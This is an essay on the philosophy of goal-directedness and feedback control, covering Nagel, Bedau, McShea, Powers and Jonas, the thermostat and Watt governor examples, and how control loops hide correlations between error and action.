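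It does not follow that the two cars are alike in everything that matters to purpose. Their steering has the same explanation, but the reason why the chase began may not. One driver has a grudge, while the other car has only a builder who might. Rosenblueth and Wiener had an account of how a pursuit stays on target, and they offered it as an account of purpose in general. Taylor, for his part, weakened his case by allowing tacit beliefs. If a belief need not be anything that the man has ever thought, it becomes harder to say why a stored setting with the same effect on behaviour could not count as one. (His argument from searches for things that do not exist does more harm to the 1943 paper, since burned keys send out no signals.)

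### What counts as a feedback loop?

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both sides in this quarrel had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds, and that nobody had given it the critical attention it deserved. The critics had mostly objected to the behaviourism and the word "teleological".

The heated room shows why intuition is not enough. Take the version with a leftover error, remove the indoor thermometer and put a sensor outside, which measures the weather and works out how cold the room would be without heating. A small computer then sets the heater's output to nine tenths of the difference between that figure and the dial setting:

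O = 0.9(R − D)

On the ordinary day, with R at 20 and D at 10, this gives an output of 9 and a room at 19 degrees, as the feedback thermostat did. The two also give the same results on the cold day and with the dial turned up. But this arrangement has no feedback, because the room's temperature does not affect the heater. Anybody who knew only the settings, the weather and the resulting temperatures could not tell the two apart.

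The two systems behave differently when something happens that the outdoor sensor cannot register. If guests arrive and warm the room by two degrees, the sensor still reads 10, the heater still adds 9, and the room goes up to 21. The thermostat would have cut its output to 7.2 and kept the room at 19.2. So to say that a system has feedback is to say what would happen if someone interfered with the controlled variable, and a record of inputs and outputs may not reveal that. An observer who can interfere can still discover feedback from outside, so part of the 1943 method still works.

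The opposite problem is that one can find a loop almost anywhere. When a ball rolls up the side of a bowl, its position determines how hard gravity pulls it back, the pull changes its speed, and its speed changes its position. On paper that is a loop, and since the pull is always towards the centre, it looks like negative feedback.

### The ball and the pendulum

Many things return to one state after a disturbance, and most of them have no goals. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and gives the examples of a marble in a bowl and a pendulum coming to rest. A definition that includes them also includes nearly every physical process that settles down, so the term "goal-directed" no longer distinguishes some systems from others.

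The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe more exactly what goal-directed systems do, and they agreed on two features. A system is persistent with respect to a state if, within limits, it compensates for whatever would otherwise keep it from that state. It is plastic if it can reach the state by different paths or from different starting points. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, and Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, still builds a definition of teleology on Braithwaite's 1947 version. Nagel's standard example was the proportion of water in human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When it rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it falls, the muscles release water into the blood.

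The heated room passes both tests. Its temperature recovers after a door has been opened, and it approaches the same temperature whether it starts at 10 degrees or at 30. The ball and the pendulum also pass. The ball rolls to the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and returns there after a push. The pendulum ends up hanging straight down after a gust of wind, wherever the gust left it. Goal-directed systems share persistence and plasticity, but these properties do not distinguish them from a ball in a bowl or a pendulum.

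Nagel therefore added a third condition, which he took from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. The variables that govern the system must be independent, so that at a given moment any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the requirement somewhat obscure, but its aim of excluding processes that simply follow from physical law is clear enough. The ball's position and the shape of the bowl fix the force that pushes the ball back, and the pendulum's restoring force is fixed in the same way. In the room, by contrast, physical law allows a heater to run at full power at 25 degrees or stay off at 5.

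Bedau asks which variables must be independent and finds a counterexample to each answer. If any two will do, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature qualifies, since temperature and gravity vary independently, yet the pendulum still has no goal. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with magnetism.

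Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the restoring force would exclude the very systems the condition was meant to include. In a working thermostat, when the weather takes ten degrees away from the room, the heater adds nine. The disturbance and the restoring force must change together for the system to be persistent.

### Nagel's restatement of 1977

Nagel returned to the problem in his Dewey Lectures of 1977, partly in answer to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He now required the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent of each other, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, whose weighted arms spin with the engine and spread as it speeds up, closing the steam valve. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because only the machine's construction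 connects the two. Nagel said that if a law of nature connected them, nobody could call the engine goal-directed.

The heated room also passes this test, because if someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater, the two vary separately. Bedau objects that the marble passes too. If the bowl shatters, gravity no longer brings the marble back, so the marble's return also depends on how someone put the system together.

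This objection is less decisive than it looks. If someone cuts the wire connecting the thermometer to the heater, the thermometer still registers the temperature, and one could still run the heater by hand at any power, whatever the temperature of the room. Shattering the bowl, by contrast, leaves no restoring force that could take one value or another. Nagel was therefore right that the two systems differ, but the difference is in how their parts are connected, and one can't find it by watching them settle.

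Nagel also accepted that his condition is relative to what people know. As Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, the variables must be ones that no known law of nature connects. In his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*, Nagel had already noted that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and stopped doing so as physics improved. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. This seems too cautious for a thermostat, because cutting the wire would stop the heater from responding to the cold even if a new law of physics changed how people describe the wire.

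The biologist Ernst Mayr rejected the feedback approach for another reason. According to Okasha, Mayr thought that negative feedback only improves the precision of a goal-directed process, and that the essential thing is a programme, such as the instructions in an animal's DNA. Because the programme exists before the process starts, it raises no worry about backward causation. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed too, although it has no goal, and that people judge whether a process has a goal without ever seeing its programme. The first reply is good, but the second, as Okasha points out, confuses how people recognise goal-directedness with what it consists in. People could recognise gold, for example, long before they knew about atoms.

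### What the ball lacks

The 1943 paper contained an answer to the example of the ball, though the later debate made little use of it. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the ball's behaviour is passive. The push that moves the ball up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy that carries it back down. Similarly, the gust of wind supplies the energy for the pendulum's return swing. When someone opens a window in the heated room, by contrast, the heat that makes up for the cold air comes from the heater's fuel.

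Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, makes nearly the same distinction. A nail that holds an object still against various forces is not a control system, because control systems draw on an energy source to keep a variable at its set value. His wording improves on the older one, which required the energy to come from the object itself. The older wording would class a gull that soars home on the wind as passive, and so without purpose. It may also exclude the cistern with its float valve, if the pressure that refills it comes from the water main.

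Kennaway also compares how the ball and a controller respond to a steady disturbance. If the bowl pushes the ball back with a force of one newton for every centimetre it is off centre, a steady draught of two newtons will hold it two centimetres off centre for as long as the draught lasts. By contrast, integral control, in which the controller adds up its error over time, brought the heated room all the way back to its setting even though the cold weather continued.

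This contrast can't define a goal-directed system. The simpler thermostat, with its proportional rule, also leaves a steady error, and raising its gain has much the same effect as making the bowl steeper. Kennaway himself notes that a nailed-down object resembles a ball in a bowl, with a much stronger restoring force. A test of zero steady error would group the proportional thermostat with the ball, but the energy source distinguishes them.

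An energy source is not enough either. A candle flame burns its own fuel and returns to upright after a light puff of air. It is active, persistent and plastic, yet few people would say it has the goal of standing upright. The flame has no separate part that registers its tilt, and no connection that one could cut to stop the correction while the flame went on burning. Nagel's idea of a removable connection, together with the requirement of an energy source, sorts these examples fairly well. Bedau would expect a more elaborate counterexample, and he describes one himself, a contraption of coupled pendulums in which the length of a rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He is right that complicated causes do not add up to a goal, but a sensor that drives a correction is a particular arrangement, which complexity alone does not produce.

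Bedau proposes that goal-directedness also requires value. The marble's return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. If a creature had such a bowl in its body as an organ of balance, the marble would move just as before, but its movement would benefit the creature. It then seems natural to say that the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Water keeps a whirlpool in a bathtub going but isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

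The organ example is persuasive about functions, but it helps less in explaining how a goal can organise behaviour. By Bedau's own description, the marble moves the same way with or without the benefit. Similarly, a thermostat in a house whose owner has died keeps the rooms at 20 degrees until the fuel runs out, although nobody is any better off. Either it still has a goal, in which case value isn't necessary, or it lost its goal when the owner died, without any change in how it works. Value may well explain why people care about some end states and build machines to reach them.

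### Direction from outside

While all of these repairs placed the missing ingredient inside the system or in its use to somebody, McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, looked for it in the surroundings. He argued that food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes, embryos and even evolution share an organisation in which an entity moves within a larger structure. In field theory, the version he developed with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, the larger structure is a field that directs the entity. In *Recent Research*, McShea describes the field round a homing torpedo as the sound that spreads from the target ship. *Field goals*, a conference abstract, adds the example of a sunflower that turns with the sun. Without the sun's rays, the flower head stops moving because it no longer has any direction to follow.

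This explains persistence and plasticity. The field extends over a wide area, so it guides the torpedo wherever the torpedo starts and wherever a current pushes it. The theory also accounts for a missile that chases a decoy, because the decoy produces its own field. The entity's internal mechanisms still matter. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a dung beetle that moves away from the dung pile wherever it starts, and grants that it could not do so without its eyes, nerves and motor controls.

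A ship's captain looks like a counterexample to McShea's account, because a small thing directs the large thing that contains it. McShea's answer depends on whether we are explaining the captain or the ship. If we are explaining the captain as he walks about on board, the stable structure around him is the ship. If we are explaining the ship with the captain in it, the structure is the earth's magnetic field, or the satellite signals he steers by. But these signals help a captain find his position without determining his destination, since two ships can leave the same harbour on the same morning, steer by the same satellites, and arrive one in Lisbon and the other in Cork.

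Field theory also widens the class of goal-directed things, which was too broad from the start. Its proponents write in Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* that it "even explains falling rocks". If a rock falls towards a goal because the earth's gravity directs it, then the ball in the bowl also moves towards a goal. McShea and Babcock would accept this, since they want to break down the usual division between systems that can intend, seek or prefer and systems that cannot. But Nagel had a good reason to refuse it, because a concept that applies to nearly every process cannot help explain what is special about a torpedo.

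*Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges the theory's account of organisms. It classes field theory with views that explain the ends of living beings without any standard by which things go well or badly for them, and says the theory models every system on an artifact, as a by-product of its relations to fields. It allows those fields to be internal as well as external, which raises a difficulty even for artifacts. Suppose two identical rooms are both at 17 degrees in the same weather. The heater is running in the room where the dial is set to 20 and off in the room where it is set to 15. A field theorist could count the dial as a further field, but then "field" means little more than "whatever does the directing". If the field is only what surrounds the rooms, it is the same for both and cannot explain why only one heater is running.

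## The reference signal

Two identical rooms are both at 17 degrees, but the heater is on in one and off in the other because their dials are set differently. The dial's position fixes the reference signal, R, which exists whether or not the room ever warms up. R is therefore the obvious stand-in for the future goal state in a machine like this. But it is easy to expect too much of R, and it can be hard to find in an animal or a steam engine.

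### What the setting specifies

R contains no instructions for behaviour, so the system could supply twice as much heat on the cold day as on the ordinary one with the same setting. In a building that also has air conditioning, the system can heat in January and cool in July without a change in the setting.

Strictly, R specifies the sensor's reading, not the temperature of the room. Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat warms the sensor by three degrees but doesn't warm the room. On the ordinary day, the sensor then settles at 19.3 degrees and the room at 16.3. The people in it are cold, although the thermostat is working as well as before. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the control theorist William Powers (1978) made this a general principle, that control systems control their input, not their output. To be useful, such a system needs a sensor that responds to what the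 user cares about and is shielded from everything else.

The dial setting, R, causes both the room temperature and the heater's output, even though nobody can work out the output from the dial alone. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if changing X from outside, independently of X's usual causes, would change Y. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) describes such an intervention as breaking the arrows that normally lead into X. In a house, people turn the dial up when they are cold, so a record of settings and temperatures might show high settings alongside chilly rooms. Choosing the setting by throwing a die removes that link. On the ordinary day, settings of 15, 20 and 25 then give room temperatures of 14.5, 19 and 23.5 degrees, and heater outputs of 4.5, 9 and 13.5.

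Nobody could run this test directly on the goal state, because changing this evening's temperature requires changing something earlier, such as the dial, the heater or the weather. The test also shows that the position of the dial's shaft affects the room. Pasting a label reading "25" over the printed "20" doesn't change the temperature, but turning the shaft behind the label does. The number matters only to the person deciding how far to turn the shaft.

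### Wiener's arrow

Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) contains a diagram of a control system that later writers copied for decades. An arrow marked "input" meets a feedback arrow at a "subtractor", and the difference between them drives the rest of the system, which produces an "output". The input arrow is the reference signal. Engineers draw it as an input because a person outside the machine sets it. Powers complained that the diagram had misled a generation of life scientists, because a psychologist takes "input" to mean a stimulus, such as a light or a sound. In an animal, Powers argued, processes inside the body set the reference, and an experimenter has no direct access to it. He wrote, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." The animal's sensory input belongs where the feedback path begins. Disturbances also act there, but Wiener left them out of the diagram.

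Anyone who mistakes the reference for a stimulus will read the loop as a chain from stimulus to response. Powers found this mistake in studies of tracking, in which a person moves a control to keep a cursor beside a mark on a screen. The researchers called the distance between cursor and mark the "error", and treated the person as a device that turns error into movement. But the distance is just something the person sees. She could equally well hold the cursor two centimetres to the left of the mark, much as a pilot who wants to lose height may keep the artificial horizon off centre. The experimenter would then record a steady error of two centimetres, while for her there would be no error. To change this, he would have to stop the experiment and persuade her to aim somewhere else. In practice he tells her where to aim at the start, so his choice of target enters the analysis as if it were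 a fact about the screen.

Yin makes a stronger charge under the heading "Wiener's Error". He argues that Wiener put the comparator, which compares P with R, outside the organism, and so reduced the organism to the final stage that turns an error into an action. Yin suggests that man-made machines misled Wiener, because their users need access to the setting.

This seems unfair to Wiener. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, quotes a passage from *Cybernetics* in which reports on the limbs' performance return to the central nervous system and combine with other sensory information to produce an output of the right size. That puts at least some of the comparing inside the animal. But the passage mentions only sensory information and nothing the animal itself contributes, so Powers's milder complaint still has force.

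### The fly in the drum

Moving the comparator does not change the equations, but it affects which experiments seem worth doing. Yin's example is a fly on a platform inside a rotating striped drum. The fly turns in the same direction as the drum, slightly more slowly. A 1984 textbook by Jeffrey Camhi treats the difference between the two speeds, the slip, as an error signal that drives the turning. On this view the fly can never quite keep up, because with no slip it would stop turning, and Camhi found this surprising. Yin replies that the slip is what the fly sees, and so is the controlled variable. The comparator is in the fly's brain, where the reference for slip is zero.

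While the reference stays at zero, E equals 0 − P, so the error is the slip with its sign reversed, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. With a gain of 9 and a drum turning at 10 degrees a second, the fly turns at 9 and the slip is 1. This is the same leftover error that kept the heated room at 19.

The two descriptions differ when the fly turns of its own accord. In a stationary drum, a turn to the left makes the stripes drift across its eyes just as they would if the drum were moving, yet the reflex doesn't turn the fly back. Horst Mittelstaedt tested whether the reflex switches off during spontaneous turns by rotating a fly's head upside down and fixing it there, which made the two eyes change places. When this fly began to turn in a stationary drum, it circled indefinitely. It moved normally once he put its head the right way up again. A reflex that was switched off could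 not have kept the fly circling. Mittelstaedt and Erich von Holst proposed that the fly's nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to cancel the visual motion that the command produces.

Hershberger (1998), in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*, explains the circling more simply. Swapping the eyes turned negative feedback into positive feedback, so each turn led to more turning. He also reduced von Holst's own diagram, step by step, to an ordinary control loop in which the central command to turn sets the target value for the visual signal. On that reading, a fly that turns left has changed its reference for slip from zero to a nonzero value, and the reflex helps it turn.

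Hershberger's and von Holst's accounts both predict the circling, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. But the normal fly's spontaneous turns are evidence against treating the fly as a device that converts slip into movement in a fixed way, because the same slip has different effects depending on what the fly is doing.

### Loops that set other loops

If a central command sets the fly's reference for slip, something must produce that command. Powers proposed that the source is often another control loop, whose output is the reference signal for the loop below. For example, a pianist who turns up the thermostat when her fingers feel cold is controlling how her fingers feel, and her output is a new R for the thermostat. Yin explains that the higher system specifies what the lower one should sense rather than what it should do.

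A higher loop that bypassed the reference would achieve very little. Suppose the pianist leaves the dial at 20 and plugs in a fan heater that on its own would warm the room by five degrees. The fan heater acts as another disturbance, raising D from 10 to 15. The main heater cuts its output from 9 to 4.5, and the room gains only half a degree. If she turns the dial up by five instead, the room gains 4.5 degrees. Yin makes the same argument about the nervous system, where a command sent straight to a lower loop's output would create an error that the loop would work to cancel.

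We move up the hierarchy by asking "why" and down it by asking "how". The heater is running because the room is below the setting. The dial is at 25 because the pianist's fingers were cold, and she cares about her fingers because she has a concert in an hour. Her intention to play already exists, so going up a level does not make the future a cause. The series has to end somewhere, and Yin ends it with what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called essential variables, such as blood glucose and body temperature, which an animal must control to survive. Their references come from evolution and development rather than from a higher loop. For blood pressure, sensors in the carotid artery send signals to the brainstem, where neurons with a built-in firing rate provide the reference.

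The loops that control essential variables directly are limited. A newborn baby can sweat when it is too hot, but it cannot get away from a fire. Its temperature loop does not register the fire until its body starts to warm up. Seeing flames and walking away from them takes many other loops, and Yin thinks this is why animals need a hierarchy.

If the series ends with built-in references, nobody has to choose the highest goal, and how animals came to have those references is a question about their history. It is less clear that people do everything for the sake of their essential variables. A hunger striker may starve for weeks to win better prison conditions. Yin could say that the striker acquired her concern for fairness through processes that usually help people survive. That might explain where her goal came from, but it would not show that she is fasting to regulate her blood sugar.

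### The weather in the fuel bill

Two outside influences act on a control loop, the reference and the disturbance, and Hershberger distinguishes them by when they become known. The reference is known a priori, because it is fixed in advance and the system then brings its input into line with it. The disturbance is known a posteriori, from the output the system needed to offset it. Hershberger's house stays at about 72 degrees Fahrenheit all winter, so its temperature is known in advance, and the fuel bill later reflects how cold it was outside.

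In the heated room with integral control, the output O settles at R − D, so D equals R − O. Someone who can't see outside but knows that the dial is set to 20 degrees and that the heater is raising the temperature by 18 can work out that the room would be at 2 degrees without it, even though the thermostat has no outdoor sensor.

The scanning tunnelling microscope uses this principle. A very fine needle moves across a surface while a small electric current crosses the gap between them. A control loop keeps the current at a set value by raising and lowering the needle, so the record of the needle's heights is a picture of the surface. Researchers at IBM used one to picture 35 xenon atoms that they had arranged to spell the company's name. Hershberger thinks something similar happens when a person watches an aircraft fly past. The eyes follow it so closely that its image hardly moves on the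 retina, and the signals that move the eyes provide the record of its path.

Such a record is reliable only if one knows how much effect the output has. If the heater has aged and delivers a third less heat than its gauge shows, the gauge will read 15 on an ordinary day. The man in the cellar will conclude that D is 5, when it is 10. Hershberger raises much the same problem for von Holst's theory, because tired muscles respond differently to the same command. He notes that the problem mostly does not arise for the eyeball, because it carries no varying load.

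The contrast also helps to identify the goal. Although the heater's output and the needle's height are present states inside a control system and affect what happens next, neither is a reference, because the system changes them as much as needed to keep something else steady.

### A governor with no dial

The Watt governor has weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. It has no dial and no comparator. The angle of the arms both senses the engine's speed and adjusts the valve, tasks that a computational design might give to separate parts. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as a model of how a mind might work without representations. He argued that we should call something a representation only if doing so helps to explain the system, and standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He did not think the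 angle of the arms represented the engine's speed just because it varies with that speed.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel replied that these explanations rely on a representation without using the word. Steam pressure turns the engine against a load, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The valve responds to the angle of the arms, and its response suits the engine's speed only because the angle stands in for that speed. For Bechtel, a representation also needs a user, which here is the valve. His account also allows for error. If rust holds the arms down, the valve stays open as if the engine were running slowly, and the engine runs too fast.

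Bechtel's argument is persuasive, given how little he requires of a representation. But on his account the governor's arms stand in for the engine's current speed, P. The puzzle about goals concerns R, the speed at which the engine is supposed to run, and he doesn't show that the governor represents that.

Weinberger argues that nothing in it does. Writers often describe the governor as keeping an engine at constant speed under varying loads, but the standard equations show that the speed depends on the load. When the arms hang steadily at an angle θ from the vertical, the forces on them balance:

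n²ω² cos θ = g/l

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n is a constant for the gearing, g is gravity and l is the length of the arms. A heavier load needs more steam, which requires lower arms. Lower arms have a larger cos θ, so the engine runs more slowly. If it runs at 100 revolutions a minute with the arms at 45 degrees, and an extra loom brings the arms down to 40 degrees, the new speed is about 96. The engine could not return to 100 with that loom attached, because at that speed the arms would rise back to 45 degrees and let in too little steam.

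Weinberger therefore prefers to say that the governor matches the supply of steam to the load. He interprets the symbol for the "desired" speed in one textbook's equations as a placeholder for whatever speed the engine settles at, although it seems to denote a fixed target.

Still, the setting of the governor's linkage acts partly like a reference. If a mechanic adjusts the linkage so that the same angle lets in more steam, the engine will run faster under any given load. By the interventionist test, the setting is therefore a cause of the engine's speed, just as the dial is a cause of the room's temperature. But the governor does not return the engine to a single speed after the load changes.

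### Is the set point in the system?

A system's set point can depend on who describes it. With the dial at 20, the thermostat's rule is O = 9(20 − P), or O = 180 − 9P. Suppose a factory makes a heater that follows this rule but has no dial. One engineer says that its set point is 20. Another writes the rule as O = 9(19 − P) + 9, and says that the set point is 19 and the heater adds a constant nine degrees. The two rules are equivalent, so the engineers agree about what the heater will do in any weather.

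The heater switches off at 20, which makes that temperature special in one respect. But the governor's equivalent is the speed at which the steam valve closes completely, and nobody would call that speed the engine's goal.

Integral control removes most of this freedom. If the factory's heater follows the rule dO/dt = 180 − 9P, the room always returns to 20 degrees, whatever the weather. Weinberger argues that integral controllers have a set point in a way that proportional controllers do not, because they have to keep track of their past deviations from a set value. That seems right for a machine with no dial. But even a proportional thermostat has a reference if it has a separate signal that one can change without changing anything else, though the room may never reach that reference and the makers choose which number to print beside it.

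Physiologists often speak of set points for body temperature or blood glucose. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* uses population data to dispute them for glucose and calcium. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* calls the body's homeostats metaphorical constructs and points out that one could postulate a "nocistat" for pain or a "psychostat" for equanimity. This caution is sensible, because a variable can stay fairly steady without a set point, as the engine's speed does. It would be hasty, though, to reject a set point just because nobody has found a comparator in the body. *Glycemia Regulation* explains that feedback diagrams suggest a separate component for each function, but in organisms several components may share a function and one may perform several.

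Better evidence comes from cases like the two rooms at 17 degrees, where the sensed value is the same but the action differs. A patient whose temperature is rising through 38 degrees at the start of a fever shivers and asks for blankets, while a runner at 38 degrees sweats. Something that acts like a thermostat dial has changed in the patient. It may be one signal or a shift in several thresholds, and it need not be a stored number.

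### Whose goal is it?

The target temperature in a fever belongs to the patient, but Yin says that a thermostat has no preferred temperature, because the preference belongs to its user. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar argument against cybernetics in 1953, when he distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. In Sachs's reconstruction of the argument, a torpedo steered by a human pilot only serves the pilot's purpose. Replacing the pilot with a regulator that connects sensors to the rudder does not give the regulator a purpose, and Jonas saw no reason why the torpedo as a whole should acquire one. In his view, the torpedo lacks need, whereas an animal depends on its surroundings even as it keeps itself distinct from them, so what happens there matters to it.

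An internal reference isn't enough to give a system a preference, so Powers and Yin would need more than the reply that an animal's reference comes from inside, while people set a torpedo's from outside. If a manufacturer seals a thermostat's dial inside the case at 20, nobody can reach the reference, but the thermostat has not acquired a preference. And if a drug increases a man's appetite, something from outside has changed his reference, but the hunger he feels is still his own.

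Sachs agrees with Jonas about cybernetics, but thinks biologists can now supply what cybernetics lacked. He draws on the organisational approach of Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others, which explains purpose by how living things maintain themselves. An organism takes in matter and energy, and its parts direct these in ways that keep one another going. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart muscle needs. This is circular causation too, but here the parts depend on one another for their existence. The thermostat's heat does nothing to build or repair the thermostat, but if an animal's temperature control fails for long enough, the animal dies and can no longer regulate its temperature at all.

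Jonas did not expect science to find such a difference. He thought even a perfect mathematical physicist would see only particles in temporary arrangements, and that people recognise purpose in other creatures because they are alive themselves. Sachs replies that biologists can describe the organisation without relying on that inner experience. Others hold that organisms have purposes because natural selection designed them, but *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes a dispute over whether this explains purpose or reduces it to a side effect of evolution.

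The organisational approach accounts well for goals such as eating and keeping warm. It accounts less well for a hunger striker's goal, which is clearly her own even though pursuing it damages the organisation that keeps her alive. An organism may be able to have goals because it maintains itself, but this cannot explain why each of those goals is its own.

Jonas's pilot suggests a further difference. If she recognises the target as a hospital ship, she can turn away, because she wanted to sink it only as a means to something else. The regulator has no higher loop that could change its target. An engineer could add one, with a sensor that detects hospital ships and a rule for avoiding them, but Jonas would say that the torpedo would then be serving two of the engineer's purposes.

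## The error signal and its missing correlation with action

The thermostat's heater runs only when there is an error, so the error looks like the immediate cause of the system's action. But a good controller leaves very little error to observe.

With the dial at 20 and the gain k raised from 9 to 99, the error on the ordinary day is 0.1 and the output is 9.9. On the cold day, the error is 0.2 and the output is 19.8. A thermometer marked in half degrees would read 20 on both days, although the heater's output doubles on the second.

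The error causes the output as much as before, but records now hardly show it. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. Suppose the disturbance, D, has a day-to-day standard deviation, or typical spread, of 5 degrees, and a visitor uses a thermometer whose random mistakes have a spread of half a degree. With k at 9, the correlation between her figures for the error and the heater's output is 0.71. With k at 99, it is only 0.10. If she measures D with an equally poor thermometer in an identical unheated room next door, the correlation between D and the output is about −0.995 at either gain. In her records, the heater appears to respond to the weather and ignore the room temperature, although room temperature is all it senses.

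### The cursor and the handle

Powers found the same pattern in people. In his 1978 experiments, a practised subject held a control stick and watched a cursor, a short bar of light that moved up and down a screen over a grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position by adding a disturbance to the stick's position. The disturbance was random but smooth, with little variation faster than one cycle every five seconds, and the subject could sense it only through the cursor. Each run began with the disturbance off, so that Powers could record where the subject chose to hold the cursor. He then switched it on for 60 seconds. He had first used regular waves, but changed to random disturbances after a critic suggested that subjects were memorising the regular pattern.

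When Powers asked for the cursor to be kept level with the centre row of dots, it strayed by about 2 per cent of its full range, while the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance. The handle's correlation with the cursor was normally below 0.1, while its correlation with the disturbance was normally above 0.99 in size. Kennaway calculates that even a correlation of 0.5 lets someone guess correctly from one variable whether the other is above its average only 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

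A researcher looking for the cause of the hand movements would normally reject the cursor, because it accounts for almost none of their variation. But the disturbance, which accounts for nearly all of that variation, can affect the subject only through the cursor.

In another run, the subject moved the cursor in a slow rhythm he chose. The handle and cursor moved in the same rhythm until the disturbance was turned on. The cursor then kept to the rhythm, but the handle began to swing irregularly. Someone watching only the subject's hand would have missed the regular part of his behaviour, which was in the cursor movement he saw.

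Anyone can repeat the basic experiment with Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), an online version that uses a mouse. The correlation between cursor and mouse usually falls between −0.2 and 0.2, while the correlation between mouse and hidden disturbance usually exceeds 0.99 in absolute value.

Marken's *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (2014) tests whether the hand responds to the cursor's speed, or some other feature of its movement, rather than its position. It applies the same disturbance twice within a minute. If some feature of the cursor's movement caused the mouse movements, Marken reasons, then identical mouse movements should go with identical cursor movements. The two records of the mouse correlate at about 0.99, but the correlation between the two records of the cursor is near zero and rarely above 0.3. Memory does not explain the matching mouse movements, since people who close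 their eyes for the second half and try to repeat their movements lose the target.

This test is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the disturbance has a spread of 100 pixels, and the hand adds unsteadiness with a spread of 5. The two mouse records will correlate at more than 0.99, because the disturbance dominates both. The two cursor records will consist mostly of unsteadiness, which differs each time, so they will hardly correlate. The small deviations that guided the hand are in those records too, but the unsteadiness hides them. Marken grants that the cursor causes the mouse movements, but says that the mouse's effect on the cursor masks this.

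### A quantity and its rate of change

The correlation can disappear even without poor thermometers or unsteady hands. Kennaway simulated a controller with no noise at all, using integral control, in which the error sets how fast the output changes. He held the reference at zero and let a smooth random disturbance vary over about a second, roughly a hundred times slower than the controller's response. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

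| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

In runs of this length, Kennaway treats correlations smaller than about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Variables that are directly linked therefore show no detectable correlation, while those with no direct link are almost perfectly correlated.

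The last figure follows from P = O + D. Since the controller keeps P nearly constant, O has to be nearly the opposite of D. The first figure depends on whether O correlates with its own rate of change, because with the reference fixed, P is a constant minus the error, and the error is proportional to the rate of change of O.

Let x be the output measured from its average over a run from time a to time b, and let x′ be its rate of change. Since x averages zero, the covariance of the two, which is the top half of the correlation formula, is the average of x multiplied by x′. That product is the rate of change of x²/2, so the average is

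[x(b)² − x(a)²] / 2(b − a)

If the output ends where it started, this fraction is exactly zero. If the output only stays within bounds, the numerator is bounded too, while the denominator grows with the length of the run. The covariance therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the correlation, provided x and x′ both keep varying.

The heated room shows why. During a cold spell, the heater's output rises from 10 to 20, then returns to 10. It passes 15 once on the way up, when the room is too cold, and once on the way down, when the room is too warm, so we can't tell from an output of 15 whether the error is positive or negative. The lack of correlation depends on the output staying within bounds, because a quantity that grows exponentially forever is proportional to its own rate of change and correlates with it perfectly.

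This does not apply to every controller. In another of Kennaway's simulations the output is proportional to the error, and the two correlate at 1.000. Even with integral control, the error correlates perfectly with the rate at which the output changes. Anyone who compares the right two quantities and measures them often enough can find the causal link in the data.

Kennaway uses a capacitor to show why measurements must be frequent. A capacitor is an electrical component in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies randomly and the readings are too far apart, each reading is unrelated to the last, and a plot of current against voltage shows no pattern. No statistical measure could then recover the link, however many readings there were.

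An incomplete record of the disturbance can also hide a correlation. In the simulated controller, P equals O + D exactly, so the sum correlates perfectly with P. When Kennaway left out one tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between P and O plus the measured part of D fell to 0.13, because the missing tenth was still several times larger than the variations in P.

Powers's subjects probably showed both effects. Their data suggested that output was proportional to accumulated error, as in integral control, and human hand movements add some noise.

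### Laws that describe the surroundings

The high correlation between disturbance and output can also mislead. It may describe only the organism's surroundings, even though it looks like a law about how the organism responds. Powers called this the behavioural illusion.

Suppose the output affects the controlled variable according to some function g, so that P = g(O) + D. If the controller keeps P at R, then O must take a value for which g(O) = R − D. The rule by which the organism turns error into output does not appear in this equation. It only has to be strong enough, and have the right sign, to keep P at R.

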